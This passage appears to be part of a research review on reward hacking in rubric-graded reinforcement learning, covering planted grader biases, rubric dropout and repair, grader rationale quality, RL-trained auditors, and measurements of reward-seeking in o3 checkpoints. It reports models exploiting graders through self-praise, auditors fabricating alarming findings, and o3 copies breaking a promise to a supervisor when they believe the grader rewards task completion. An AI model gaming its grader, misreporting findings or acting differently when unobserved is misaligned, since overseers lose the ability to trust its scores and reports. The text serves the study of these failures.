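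The exact rates are not very reliable. When Qin and colleagues kept the same rubrics and answers but changed the setup that decided which answers were dishonest, the success rate on the hard questions rose from 33.3 per cent to 75.6 per cent in one version and 66.7 per cent in another. The failure still matters for safety because a specification often requires the model to say that it doesn't know or can't responsibly answer, and a grader using a carelessly written rubric will mark that down as unhelpful.

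### How fast a model finds a bias

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting one known bias at a time:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer shows the planted feature and 0 if not. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on medical conversations, which made eight combinations. In six of them the model found the bias and exploited it.

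The model found the biases at different times, from step 68 for blessings in medical answers to step 478 for self-praise in instruction-following. It tended to find a bias sooner if, early in training, good answers showed the favored feature more often than bad ones. Self-praise was rarer in good answers, so ordinary training discouraged it at first. The evidence comes from only six runs on one small model, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces features that often appear in successful answers.

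Sympathetic phrases and advice to see a professional are common in good answers to sensitive questions, so a safety grader that slightly favors them would be easy to exploit. This may be why some of the assistants Anthropic trained with Constitutional AI in 2022 overused stock reassurances.

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself.

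Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when the exploitation began, without being told which bias they had planted. The best version was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The agent also detects exploitation without repairing anything.

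### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every training step. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each step. It removes the same criteria for every answer to a prompt because GRPO compares those answers with one another.

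On average, dropout favours the same answers as before. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that out. What changes is how much the lead varies from step to step:

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared contributions of each criterion)

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second gets 1 point from each of four. With f at 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The first answer's lead should be slower to learn from because it is a noisier signal. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

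To test it, they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to separate test questions. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

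The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and it barely changed the peak in medicine. In both subjects, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. The smallest model gained nothing from 50 per cent dropout in medicine. Each condition had only one run.

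Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria state the same requirement, dropping each half the time removes the requirement on only a quarter of the steps. A variant that drops similar criteria together further improved scores late in training in both subjects.

Dropout can weaken a safety rubric. With a longer version of the toothache rubric, an answer that recommends an overdose isn't penalized for it on any step that leaves out the pitfall about overdoses, and it may well be the most complete answer in the group. A developer would probably want to exempt such criteria from dropout, but then they would be fixed targets again. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

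### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find and fix errors in the rubric itself. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. A second copy, acting as the judge, confirms the defect is real, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

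The rubrics were tested by using them to pick the better of two prepared answers. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked correctly 77.1 per cent of the time, 3.1 points above the best competing method. On the only safety set, they scored 91.6 per cent, a modest gain over the 89.9 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go, with much less work.

On that set, three models that other researchers had trained specifically to write rubrics scored only 65.8 to 74.8 per cent on safety. Their small size may explain part of this, but a model that writes good general rubrics may not write good safety rubrics. The repair method is also limited to defects that the attacking model finds and the judge recognises.

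### Right for the wrong reasons

A grader can also reach the right verdict by a bad route, which ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked graders to compare two answers and list their reasons. They then matched these against the reasons that human experts had given:

rationale consistency = average share of the experts' reasons that the grader also gave

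Each of the grader's reasons can match only one of the experts', so a single vague remark can't count several times.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the same answer as the expert. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other answer broke the limit and never named the game. o3-mini gave none of them. It cited the emojis and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length.

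That grader would be easy to exploit, because a model in training could learn to write the heading and ignore the limit. The equivalent in safety is an answer that contains a promise to stay within the rules but breaks them. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4.

The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, then trained graders with a reward that multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict, so a correct verdict with poor reasons earns little. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised accuracy on two tests of graders by 3 and 7 points, and rationale consistency from 25 to 37 per cent. A model trained against the improved grader also did 7 per cent better at creative writing.

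The method requires people to write down their reasons, which brings back some of the human labelling that rubrics were meant to avoid. A grader that has learned to list the experts' reasons may not have used them in its judgment. These graders also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. A rubric specifies what the grader should look at, but the grader may still not count the characters.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

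*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) is closer to safety work than the studies in medicine and science. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Rosu and Wang first scored each investigation on its own, using two versions of the reward. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a yes-or-no score on models with a behaviour planted in their instructions. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

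They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which proved more robust. The auditor matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their combined measure. But its training had to include investigations of models with nothing hidden in them to keep false alarms rare, much as a chatbot's training needs harmless prompts to keep it from refusing everything. Because comparisons were more robust, they may be worth keeping where a single score is easy to inflate, even though rubrics had partly replaced them.

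### Does training teach models to seek reward?

A model can exploit a grader it is unaware of if it stumbles on a habit that scores well. A more worrying possibility is *reward-seeking*, in which the model reasons about what its grader rewards and acts on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

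The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The more the copies' behaviour differs, with each favouring what its documents say the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might recognise that as a test.

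They applied this to o3 checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model has promised something to a supervisor and must break the promise to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
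| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as double quotation marks, over those of users or developers. Its response to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was stronger on some tests than others, and the results come from intermediate versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released.

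A separate experiment tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests to earn reward. These models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. So learning to exploit one kind of check may make a model more responsive to graders in general.

None of these experiments trained a model with a safety rubric, so they don't show that safety graders create reward-seekers, but they do suggest how a reward-seeker would behave under one. The late copy of o3 broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Such a model would probably get excellent safety scores from weak and strong graders alike, and we wouldn't know how it would behave when it thought nobody was grading. Improving the rubric wouldn't help much, because the model's graded answers would already satisfy it.

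Theory gives some reason to expect more of this. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model on every kind of task, whereas a habit that suits one kind earns reward only there. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a mathematical toy model, therefore proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. DeepSeek-V3.2's training was varied in this way, mixing mathematics, code, agent tasks and rubrics in a single run. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They want to use such measurements to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

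*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after its training on verifiable rewards. The study was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.
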